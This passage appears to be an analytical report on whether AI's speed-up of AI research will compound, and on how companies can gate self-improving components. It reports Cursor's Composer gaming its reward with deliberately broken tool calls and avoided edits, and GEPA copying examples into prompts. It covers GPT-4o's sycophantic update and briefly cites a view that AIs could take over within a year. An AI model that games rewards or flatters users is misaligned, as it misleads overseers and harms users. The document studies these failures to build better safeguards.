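Cotra then argues that uplift should keep growing as models improve. The post's subtitle reads, "If acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". But growing uplift does not guarantee that acceleration will compound. As Cotra acknowledges, uplift has to keep rising just to hold progress at its new pace, because faster progress makes ideas harder to find sooner. Researchers could therefore report ever larger gains from AI while the models kept improving at a constant rate.

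The date also depends on how strongly acceleration compounds. In the opening example, each year's worth of progress doubled the pace, and all later stages together took 12 months. If each one raised the pace by 40% instead, they would take 21 months, and at 20% they would take three years. If the percentage kept shrinking, the total time might grow without limit. METR's estimate of a single average pace since October 2025 isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

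### Whether extra labour can replace compute

Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and experiments need chips. If AI multiplies the amount of research labour while the supply of chips stays fixed, the benefit depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The table shows the standard formula with equal weights for labour and compute:

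| How easily labour replaces compute | Research output with 10 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 5.5 times | No limit |
| Moderately (σ = 1, as Cotra assumes) | 3.2 times | No limit |
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| Not at all (σ = 0) | No gain | No gain |

Labour could replace compute if, for example, researchers designed better experiments, stopped unpromising ones early or learned more from small models, but not if a method's value became clear only in a very large training run.

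*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimated σ from data on AI companies and got opposite results from two models. In the first, labour and compute were strong substitutes. The second accounted for frontier experiments growing larger over time and estimated σ to be close to zero, which would rule out explosive progress without much more compute. The data were limited, particularly on wages and research compute.

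The dispute is therefore largely about whether useful experiments must grow with the biggest models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and that better extrapolation methods might extend this. On the other side, Epoch AI estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. That shows how much companies value experiments, but it doesn't measure the compute they could save with better researchers.

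Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, uses the recent acceleration as a partial test of whether compute limits AI progress. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, and METR thinks AI was the main reason. This counts against the view that extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra compute. It doesn't test the more moderate view that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, since progress hasn't reached that pace.

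According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of individual bottlenecks. A direct experiment would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper alternatives, which are to vary only AI labour or to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

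Even plentiful experiments might not help if new algorithms work only at larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until training compute also increases. Real algorithms are unlikely to be this restrictive, but studies have found that past algorithmic progress helped large models more than small ones.

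### Data, chips and training time

Models also need training data. Chan and colleagues report that internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. For programming and mathematics, companies have partly replaced this text with problems that models attempt and a computer checks. AI research may be well suited to this approach, because an agent can change training code and see whether the result improves. Biology is harder because feedback often requires slow, expensive laboratory work.

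The researcher Beren Millidge argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", such as better filtering of training text. Some of those gains happen only once, but others may continue because AI can help build new training tasks. Data could therefore either limit the self-improvement loop or become one of the things it improves.

More chips would relax several of these limits, but hardware takes years to design, manufacture and install. Cunningham and colleagues describe a slower economic loop in which more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. This loop could eventually push total feedback above one even if software alone couldn't. Local opposition is also an obstacle, and in the United States it led companies to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

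Development time can also limit how fast gains compound. A long training run can take three months or more, followed by testing and release to staff. In Burtsev's model, a gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each development cycle, however much research the company does. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, the extra gains could double every six months at most. A company could shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving one model after its main training run, but nobody knows how far that can go.

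### Tasks that still need people

In Tadepalli's model, if AI could do half of all research tasks and companies had unlimited AI labour, research output would rise at most about sixfold, because people would still have to do the other half. At 90%, the ceiling is about 370 times today's output. The limit rises steeply as automation spreads because people can concentrate on the tasks that remain. These numbers depend on the model's assumption about how well tasks can replace each other. If tasks couldn't replace each other at all, the ceilings would be 2 and 10 times today's output.

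Deciding what to work on may be among the last tasks to be automated. Chen and colleagues divide this into checking whether a research direction has succeeded and choosing what is worth evaluating. Better evaluators could help with the first problem but don't solve the second. An AI system could become excellent at improving a score without detecting that the score had stopped being useful.

AI still has weaknesses in execution too. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. It isn't clear how long either weakness will last or how much human attention it will need. Setting the direction may hardly slow an automated laboratory if it takes a few experienced people an hour a day, but it could hold back the whole process if it takes months of learning from failed projects.

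### Acceleration that stays narrow or stops

The loop only requires AI to improve at finding better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration includes only the narrow ones.

If agents get much better at writing training code, they might produce models that are better still at programming and mathematics. Those models might improve only slowly at running a company or treating patients, because the new algorithms do little for skills that computers can't check and good data on those skills remain scarce. Scores on benchmarks full of checkable problems would then rise very quickly, while most workplaces saw ordinary progress. METR's finding of doubled progress applies to well-specified tasks, so it is compatible with this kind of narrow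 acceleration.

The effects outside AI could still be large and uneven. Cunningham and colleagues say progress might be very fast on long-standing mathematical puzzles and in computational chemistry. A narrow system might also discover a way for models to learn from much less data, which could turn narrow progress into broad progress.

Acceleration can also stop because the parts of training that AI hasn't improved limit the overall gain, which is also why AlphaEvolve's faster kernel saved so little of Gemini's training time. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, so overall efficiency rises by a factor of about 1.8. Another tenfold improvement cuts the total only to 50.5. The first gain might speed up the search for the second, but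 overall efficiency can't more than double until AI also improves the other process.

Some processes can improve only so far. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can get at most twice as fast on that chip. Agents are likely to progress fastest on such problems because the results are easy to measure. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt, in which the condition for self-sustaining acceleration holds for a period and then stops holding.

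Burtsev's model produces a spurt in a similar way. Research within one approach gets harder as it nears that approach's limit. If today's models are at 0, the limit is at 1, and the feedback has a constant strength of 5, Burtsev's reference formula gives these reproduction numbers:

| Capability | Difficulty | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.5 |

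For illustration, Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. The gains would then still be compounding when AI reached AGI but would stop compounding before superintelligence. Progress would continue at a slowing rate, and a scientific breakthrough could move the limit and start another spurt.

Several companies together may also pass the threshold even if none does alone. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.6 from its own improvements and gains another 0.5 from the other's published research, products and former staff. The combined number is 1.1. An assessment of one company, such as METR's, could therefore miss compounding across the industry.

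### Four views of what happens next

**Compounding is near.** Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, make the most detailed case for this view in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

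Their argument rests on several estimates. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives a date before the end of 2027, even without further acceleration. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that AI leads gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of uplift gives mid-2028. Their full model, adjusted to match the 1.7-fold speed-up implied by METR's figures, gives a median date of February 2027. That date moves later if they also assume a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

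These methods give similar results partly because they rely on much of the same evidence from Anthropic. METR's report also surprised the group, whose most aggressive forecast three months earlier had put even the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. This surprise is a good reason to shorten a forecast, but also a reason to be cautious about a model that had just underestimated the speed-up.

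Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If agents had taken over much more of the research by late 2027 but Anthropic's models were still improving at about twice the old pace, that would be strong evidence against the view that compounding is near.

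Cunningham and colleagues tentatively conclude that the loop is getting stronger but hasn't passed the threshold, and Chan and colleagues hold a similar view. This explains why AI can already be speeding up research considerably without having started an explosion. It also fits the rapid rise in staff uplift, which suggests that each new model helps more than earlier ones did.

Davidson comes close to this view after checking each link against METR's report. The link from capability to research labour now looks much stronger than Davidson had thought, and the links from labour to research effort and from effort to capability look slightly stronger. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way". If several generations of models improved at an increasing pace without faster growth in chips or staff, the loop would probably have passed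 the threshold already. If uplift per ECI point levelled off, the loop would no longer be getting stronger.

**Bottlenecks will hold.** The best quantitative support for this view is Whitfill and Wu's second model, in which labour can hardly replace compute. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, who had experts review AI-written papers, also doubt that agents' success on easily checked tasks will lead to explosive progress across AI research. Past experience favours this view too, because growth in finite systems usually slows. *From AGI to ASI* describes the typical pattern as an S-shaped curve, in which rapid growth levels off when it meets some constraint.

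People who make this argument rarely say when the constraint will take effect, which weakens it. A limit at 20 times today's pace would still allow enormous changes. Progress at several times the old pace, without faster growth in compute, would rule out the tighter limits. A trial would also rule them out if extra AI labour alone sped up frontier research almost as much as extra labour and compute together.

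One view is that current methods lack something essential. Chen and colleagues give some of the best evidence for this, though they don't claim that progress will stop. Nearly all the loops they surveyed improve a system against a standard that people chose, and no system has shown that it can keep choosing worthwhile goals for itself. *From AGI to ASI*, by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, also raises the possibility that the current approach will reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

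The simplest version of this view, that current models can't make important discoveries, is already false. For instance, OpenAI's agents proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations can blow up in finite time. But people had posed that problem long before, and a computer could check the proof. Stronger evidence against this view would be agents that repeatedly chose their own research questions, noticed when a benchmark had become misleading, and produced work that experts accepted in fields that have no ready-made measure of success.

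## Building self-improving components into working systems

A company can use components that improve themselves without knowing whether AI progress will compound. It does have to decide how much they may change before a person approves. Companies already use four arrangements, listed here roughly in order of how much they leave to the system:

| Arrangement | What changes | What stays fixed | What checks a change |
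|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation before release | Prompts or code | The model's weights, the examples and the metric | Tests and people, before users see it |
| Stored memories and skills | Notes that the agent reads in later tasks | The weights, and the code that saves and finds notes | Often nothing until a problem appears |
| Retraining on user behaviour | The weights | The reward formula, the training method and the release tests | Mainly tests, every few hours |
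| Tools the agent rewrites in service | The program around the model | The weights, and any code the agent can't reach | Often only the agent |

### Optimising prompts before release

DSPy is an open-source framework for improving prompts automatically. A developer supplies a task, some examples and a metric, and DSPy searches for prompts that score well. One of its search methods, GEPA, works like this:

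1. GEPA takes a prompt from its pool and runs the system on a few training examples.
2. A language model reads the record of those runs, with the scores and any written feedback such as compiler errors, and rewrites the prompt.
3. The system tries the same examples again. If the score rises, the new prompt joins the pool and GEPA tests it on a validation set.
4. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

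In step 1, GEPA chooses a prompt to rewrite from those that do best on at least one validation example, so a prompt that is mediocre overall can still be chosen if it solves a case the others miss. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared this with always rewriting the top-scoring prompt. On four tasks with the small open model Qwen3-8B, GEPA's method raised scores by 12.4 points on average, compared with 6.1 for the simpler method.

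On six tasks, GEPA raised a model's average test score from 45.2 to 54.9 with about 3,900 runs of the system. Reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, raised the same model's average to 48.9 with 24,000 runs, though it did better than GEPA on competition maths (38% against 32%).

Dropbox uses GEPA to improve the prompt for a judge that rates a document's relevance to a search from 1 to 5. *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* (Wang and Meyerzon, 2026) describes moving the judge from OpenAI's o3 to a much cheaper open model. The prompt written for o3 did worse on the new model, so the engineers gave GEPA human ratings with explanations. The judge's error fell from 8.83 to 4.86 on a 100-point scale, and adapting it took one or two days instead of one or two weeks. In early attempts, GEPA copied keywords and usernames from the examples into the prompt and sometimes changed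 the rating scale, so the engineers added rules against both.

Dropbox then used judges tuned this way to improve the prompt of its chat agent. For each candidate prompt, the agent replayed past internal conversations and the judges scored the results. *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses* (Jumani and Meyerzon, 2026) reports 26% fewer incomplete answers after launch and 5.4% fewer tokens. If the same judges scored the answers after launch, some of the drop in incomplete answers could reflect their biases, though checking them against human labels reduces that risk.

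Optimisation is most valuable when a company makes many similar calls to a model and can move them to a cheaper one. Databricks, which helped develop GEPA, reports that an optimised open model beat Claude Opus 4.1 by about 3% on business tasks at roughly a ninetieth of the serving cost. According to the DSPy project's list of users, Shopify cut the yearly cost of one task about 550-fold. Both figures come from organisations that promote the method.

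A better prompt can also cost more to run. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA improved two measures by 1.5 and 2.8 points but lengthened a reviewer's prompt from 358 to 1,599 tokens, which adds to the cost of every call. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) found that GEPA raised accuracy on a set of maths problems from 85.2% to 90.8% and cut response time by 30%. Part of the accuracy gain came from writing answers in the form the grader expected, which is useful in a product, rather than from better mathematics. In *p1* (2026), GEPA scored close to the original model on a varied mix of reasoning problems and tended to memorise examples.

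Memorised details become a problem when the work changes. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, optimised a command-line agent on one set of tasks, then tested it on a larger set that included new ones. GEPA's prompt raised the pass rate on the original tasks from 62.5% to 70.8%, but on the larger set it scored 54.5%, below the unoptimised agent's 56.8%. That drop means little by itself, since it is consistent with a difference of one success in 44 attempts. The prompt is better evidence because it had grown from 5 lines to 103, mostly lessons about particular tasks. The best method in the comparison, which belongs to the researchers' own company, rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already do. This rule is sensible with any optimiser.

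### Storing memories and skills

An agent with memory saves notes at the end of a task, such as facts about the user or a set of instructions, and a search tool adds the relevant ones to the prompt of a later task. Wang and colleagues list several such systems: Mem0 and Letta, which provide general memory for agents; Dreaming, an Anthropic feature that consolidates past sessions; and Hermes, a Nous Research agent that writes and reorganises its own skills. These systems usually check an update only after making it, if they check it at all.

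The measured benefits are uneven. PAST-Bench tests whether stored experience helps in later tasks, and in many of its scenarios turning memory on doesn't help, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement*. On SkillsBench, only instructions written by people helped.

Memory is most likely to be worthwhile for facts that are needed repeatedly and are otherwise unavailable to the model, such as how a team builds its software or which format a client wants. General advice that the model wrote for itself needs stronger evidence. A team can easily get that evidence by running the same tasks with memory on and off. It should also record where each note came from, because one wrong note can affect every task that retrieves it. A skill that contains code needs the same review as any other code.

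### Retraining on what users do

Cursor, a code editor, suggests edits that users accept by pressing the Tab key. The model behind this feature handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

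0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by suggesting something only when p is above 25%. Each update needs data from the current version, so every 1.5 to 2 hours Cursor releases a new version, watches what users do and trains again.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions should have stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all of the benefit came from interrupting users less often with unwanted suggestions.

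Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Software in the editor turns users' reactions into rewards, the training system updates the weights, and Cursor releases the new version if tests show no significant decline. In a randomised comparison, 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in the code, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%.

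Composer also found ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Monitoring showed the share of responses with edits falling sharply, and the team changed the reward.

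Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use because people with work to do will notice, but this applies only to failures that users can see and dislike. GitHub originally optimised its Copilot assistant for acceptance rate, which can favour short, simple suggestions that people accept readily. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company now also measures how much accepted text stays in the code.

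This arrangement suits products with enormous traffic and feedback within minutes or hours. The signal from any one user is so noisy that each update needs a very large batch. A company with a few thousand users would usually get more from labelling examples and optimising prompts.

### Letting agents alter their own tools

When an agent writes itself a new tool in Pi, the file stays in a folder that Pi searches automatically, so later sessions also start with it. *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes two ways to keep such changes manageable. Amp, another agent program, stores its plugins with the project's code, where a team can review them. DeepSeek Harness reverses a plugin's side effects when it unloads the plugin.

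The best public numbers come from changes made before release. Cline, a coding agent, went from 47% to 57% on Terminal-Bench with Claude Opus 4.5 after people repeatedly inspected its failures and fixed them. A few months later, an agent applied the same method to Kimi K3's scaffold. Neither result shows how a system would perform after months of changing itself while customers use it.

For now, letting an agent make its own tools is easiest to justify in a sandbox or on a developer's own machine, where a custom tool saves repeated work and mistakes are easy to undo. The tool can also run a long series of operations without filling the model's context with intermediate results. The permissions, logs and tests should be kept where the agent can't write to them.

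### The release gate

Whichever arrangement a company chooses, a release gate can stop bad changes from reaching everyone:

1. Draw a sealed test set from the tasks the system will really face. Neither the developers nor the improver may use it to design changes.
2. Run the candidate and the current version on the same tasks. A task that both pass or both fail gives no sign of which is better, so count only the disagreements.
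3. Promote the candidate only if it wins by more than chance could easily explain.
4. Release it to a small, random share of users and compare them with everyone else.
5. Monitor complaints, costs and other measures that played no part in training, with limits agreed in advance.
6. Roll back if a measure crosses its limit. Restore the old prompts, tools and memories along with the weights, since notes saved by a bad version would otherwise survive it.

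Step 3 is difficult when a loop keeps reusing the same test set. Sun and colleagues designed a rule called REUSE for this case. The improver receives only the name of the promoted candidate, if any, and not the scores, so later candidates can adapt to the test set only through that short list of decisions. REUSE takes a total allowance for error, such as a 5% chance of ever accepting a false improvement, and divides it among all the comparisons that could arise from any sequence of decisions.

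In the forest-cover experiment, up to 20.7% of the changes accepted under existing rules were false, while REUSE accepted no false changes. With 2,000 test examples, REUSE accepted 3.2 changes per run, compared with 13.0 for the rule that kept any candidate with a higher score. Their final gains were almost identical, at 7.02 and 7.04 points. Dividing the allowance equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons also prevented false promotions, but it blocked so many real improvements that the gain was only 2.35 points. REUSE gives more of the allowance to early decisions, when large improvements are easier to find. Sun and colleagues tested it on only one classification task, and agents are slower and more expensive to test.

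### A worked example

Suppose a company has a support agent and a sealed set of 2,000 past requests, each with a pass-or-fail check. It tests one candidate per round and wants at most a 5% chance of ever promoting a false improvement. In round t, after p promotions, REUSE allows an error probability of

δ = 0.05 / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × H]

where H is the number of ways those p promotions could have been spread over the earlier rounds. In the first round H is 1, so δ is 0.05/4, or 1.25%.

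If the two versions get different results on a share d of the n requests, the smallest gain the gate can reliably detect is roughly

√(2d × ln(2/δ) / n)

With d at 10%, that is √(0.2 × 5.08 / 2,000), or about 2.3 percentage points. The formula is an approximation for large tests, but the exact rule gives a similar answer. The versions would disagree on about 200 requests, and the candidate would have to win at least 119 of them. A candidate that was truly 2.3 points better would pass about 70% of the time.

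The bar rises as the loop continues. By round 10, after three promotions, H is 84 and δ is about three in ten million:

| Sealed requests | Smallest gain, round 1 | Smallest gain, round 10 after three promotions |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.5 points | 8.0 points |
| 2,000 | 2.3 points | 4.0 points |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | 1.8 points |

Halving the smallest detectable gain takes four times as many requests. With 2,000 requests, a 1.5-point gain, like one of those from the longer reviewer prompt, would usually fail this gate even in the first round. The company could collect more requests, test several small changes together, or accept a higher risk of error. It could also draw a fresh sealed set, which restarts the count but carries its own 5% risk.

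Large rewrites are harder to judge than small edits. If a new prompt changed the result on 40% of requests instead of 10%, the smallest detectable gain in round 1 would double to 4.5 points. This is one reason to limit the optimiser to small, targeted changes, as Dropbox did with its production systems.

### When the tests agreed and the update was bad

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

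OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

The update did well on the usual tests, and a small group of users who tried it in a randomised comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and no measurement to weigh against the favourable results, and it released the update. The Decoder reports that this version, known internally as "HH", had won the comparison because users came back more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned against releasing it.

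A stricter statistical rule would not have helped, because users did seem to prefer the new version. The comparison relied partly on thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had just added to the training reward, so it shared the reward's bias and couldn't serve as an independent check. A separate test of whether the model agreed with false or harmful statements might have caught the problem, if a bad result could block the release regardless of other scores.

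Monitoring and rollback worked better. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see problems in the model's behavior. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Rolling back an update doesn't remove problems that the earlier version already had. The Decoder notes that the version OpenAI restored had sycophancy issues of its own. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI's leaders were already receiving puzzling emails in March from people describing extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT.

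Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let behaviour problems block a launch even when metrics were good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and said it would announce even subtle updates. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* introduced further tests, including one for emotional reliance on the model. It reported that an update made with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. OpenAI measured this itself, but the result shows that the company was testing directly for a kind of harm that user ratings had missed.

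### Designs sold as ready for AGI

Some vendors and architects describe their designs as ready for AGI, but nobody can test that claim directly until an AGI exists. The designs usually combine three features that already have practical uses: a common interface to replaceable models, groups of agents under a coordinator, and autonomy that increases in stages.

A common interface makes it easier to change suppliers and to control access in one place. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), for example, gives agents a standard way to find and use tools, so a company can connect a database once instead of separately for every agent. But models behind the same interface may not perform equally well. When Dropbox tried a small model called Gemma as its relevance judge, more than 40% of the answers were in a broken format. After optimisation only 9 of 856 were, but the model still wasn't good enough for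 Dropbox's most demanding uses. Prompts optimised for one model can work well on another. Those that Agrawal and colleagues optimised for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the gain from optimising for GPT-4.1 Mini directly.

A company should expect to retest and retune its system whenever it changes models. Its own set of realistic tests will help more with the next model than any particular interface will. A far more capable model could replace the current one without other changes only if the old prompts, permissions and checks still suited it.

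Groups of agents are useful when work divides into parts that someone can check separately. *AGI Systems*, a chapter of a textbook on machine-learning systems, goes further and calls AGI "primarily a systems integration challenge", supporting this with analogies to the brain and to a company with a chief executive and specialist departments. Building systems from separate parts is reasonable, since the parts are easier to replace and faults are easier to trace, but the claim about AGI remains a hypothesis. Nine agents working together did very well on Anthropic's weak-to-strong problem, where a server scored every attempt, but adding agents doesn't create a reliable score for problems that lack one. A panel of model judges may not provide one either, as Zhou's experiment showed.

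*The AI Autonomy Spectrum* (Santana, 2026) arranges seven designs from fixed pipelines, in which developers set every step, to agents that choose their own actions and discover new tools. Santana stresses that this is "not a maturity model," so full autonomy is not the natural goal for a product. Santana recommends the simplest design that solves the problem, because each increase in autonomy makes a system harder to monitor and govern.

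Raising autonomy in stages is still sensible if each stage depends on evidence. An agent might begin by drafting replies, then send routine ones, and later issue small refunds. If it handles 1,000 supervised cases without a serious error, its serious error rate could be as high as 0.3% (the 95% upper confidence bound), which would mean up to 30 serious errors a day at 10,000 cases a day. The record also applies only to similar cases, so drafting good replies doesn't show that an agent can resist a customer trying to trick it into a refund.

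Staged autonomy is hardest to apply to a component that keeps changing, because its track record comes from earlier versions. A model that retrains every five hours will be replaced long before anyone can supervise 1,000 of its difficult cases. The company has to judge the update process instead, by checking how often its release gate lets through a version that people later have to withdraw.

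## Planning when the claims are uncertain

Few organisations can check for themselves whether Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, let alone whether the pace will double again. They still have to sign contracts, hire people and set budgets. One workable procedure has five steps:

1. Write down the decision, its deadline, and the facts about AI that could change it.
2. Weigh each claim about those facts by who made it and what they were able to see.
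3. Describe a few scenarios, give each a probability, and compare the options across all of them.
4. Find the assumption that would reverse the choice.
5. Choose a measurement that would show whether that assumption is wrong, and agree in advance what result will change the plan.

The first step can make the others unnecessary. For example, a council with a failing payroll system has to replace it this year whether or not AI progress compounds.

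### How much weight a claim deserves

Some sources would make a claim whether or not it was true, so hearing it from them shouldn't change anyone's mind much. Bayes' rule expresses this in numbers:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the claim if it is true / chance of the claim if it is false)

Suppose a planner sees a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a coding agent would halve the cost of maintaining the organisation's software. If the vendor would advertise that saving 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it weren't, the advertisement multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises the probability to 27%. If an independent tester would report the saving 70% of the time if it were real and 10% if it weren't, the tester's report would multiply the original odds by 7 and raise the probability from 20% to 64%. These percentages are invented, but asking what a source would have said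 if the claim were false is useful even without numbers.

Laboratories with undisclosed data know the most, and they decide how much of it to publish. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect companies to publish strong benchmark results willingly but warn that companies may omit the weak ones. Statements that go against a company's interest, such as Anthropic's admission that its code counts exaggerate productivity, therefore deserve more weight.

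Even a laboratory may not notice a change in time, so its statement that nothing has changed yet is weaker evidence than it sounds. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the securities filing Anthropic made before its stock market launch. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that it had already missed one in this way.

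An outside evaluator has less reason to exaggerate, but the terms of access matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's August report for METR. The reviewers saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the November assessment of Anthropic's pace, METR had far more data and could disclose which conclusions depended on redacted evidence. But so much was missing that, as Brinsa reports, METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

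Another consideration is that METR, which is funded by donations, gets access and free model use from AI companies, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. These considerations don't justify dismissing METR's estimate that the pace has about doubled, but they are a reason to plan with its whole range, from 1.3 to 3 times.

Claims from vendors and preprints are usually strong enough to justify a trial, but not a budget. A vendor can see its customers' results but tends to publicise the best ones, and those customers may have had unusually suitable work. A preprint normally describes its method in enough detail for someone else to try it, but the census by Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that few researchers who call their systems recursive have run the whole loop more than once and audited the results.

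Planners should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. News stories, blog posts and several new forecasts in November 2026 reached similar conclusions about Anthropic's acceleration, but nearly all relied on METR's report, which relied on Anthropic's data.

### What the forecasters were asked

Planners can get some numbers from three surveys from 2025 and 2026. The first is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (superforecasters are people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments). The second is a pilot study that METR (2025) ran with the same institute on the effects of automating AI research. The third is Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), which uses August polls of its staff and of US adults.

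| Survey | What people had to estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | The year in which more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100 | Median of 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |
| METR pilot, 2025 | The chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute will grow by at least as large a factor as it did between the start of 2018 and the start of 2024 | Median of 20% for 8 experts, 8% for 10 superforecasters |
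| Anthropic, August 2026 | Whether AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | Yes for 91% of responding staff and 39% of US adults |

The first and last rows are about very different achievements, so they don't conflict, although they appear to. The institute uses a much stricter definition of AGI than the common one. It requires an AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and to cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. An AI could make a Nobel-level discovery in chemistry and still not meet this definition if it were only average at tax law.

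The 2050 date is also conditional on the panel agreeing that AGI exists before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying this by the conditional forecasts gives a rough probability of 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25) and 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). These are forecasts of what a panel will say, which may differ from what its members believe about the technology. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise an earlier report on the same panel because the report had misdescribed a question framed this way.

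METR's question requires six years of growth in effective compute to fit into two. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra chips, so a model trained with twice the compute and algorithms twice as efficient has four times the effective compute. The last two-year period that could qualify starts in January 2027.

METR also asked what evidence would change people's minds. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' estimate would rise from 8% to 18%, close to the experts' 20.5%. If AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, neither group's estimate would change much, because many of them already expected that by 2027.

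Knowing how fast AI will progress would not settle how it will affect society, though. The pilot included four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. For each event, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained when both groups assumed progress had become three or ten times as fast. With 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude, these medians are only suggestive.

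### How recent forecasts have turned out

People can already check one forecast from the institute's 2026 survey. Participants predicted how long a skilled person would need for the longest software tasks that a model could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

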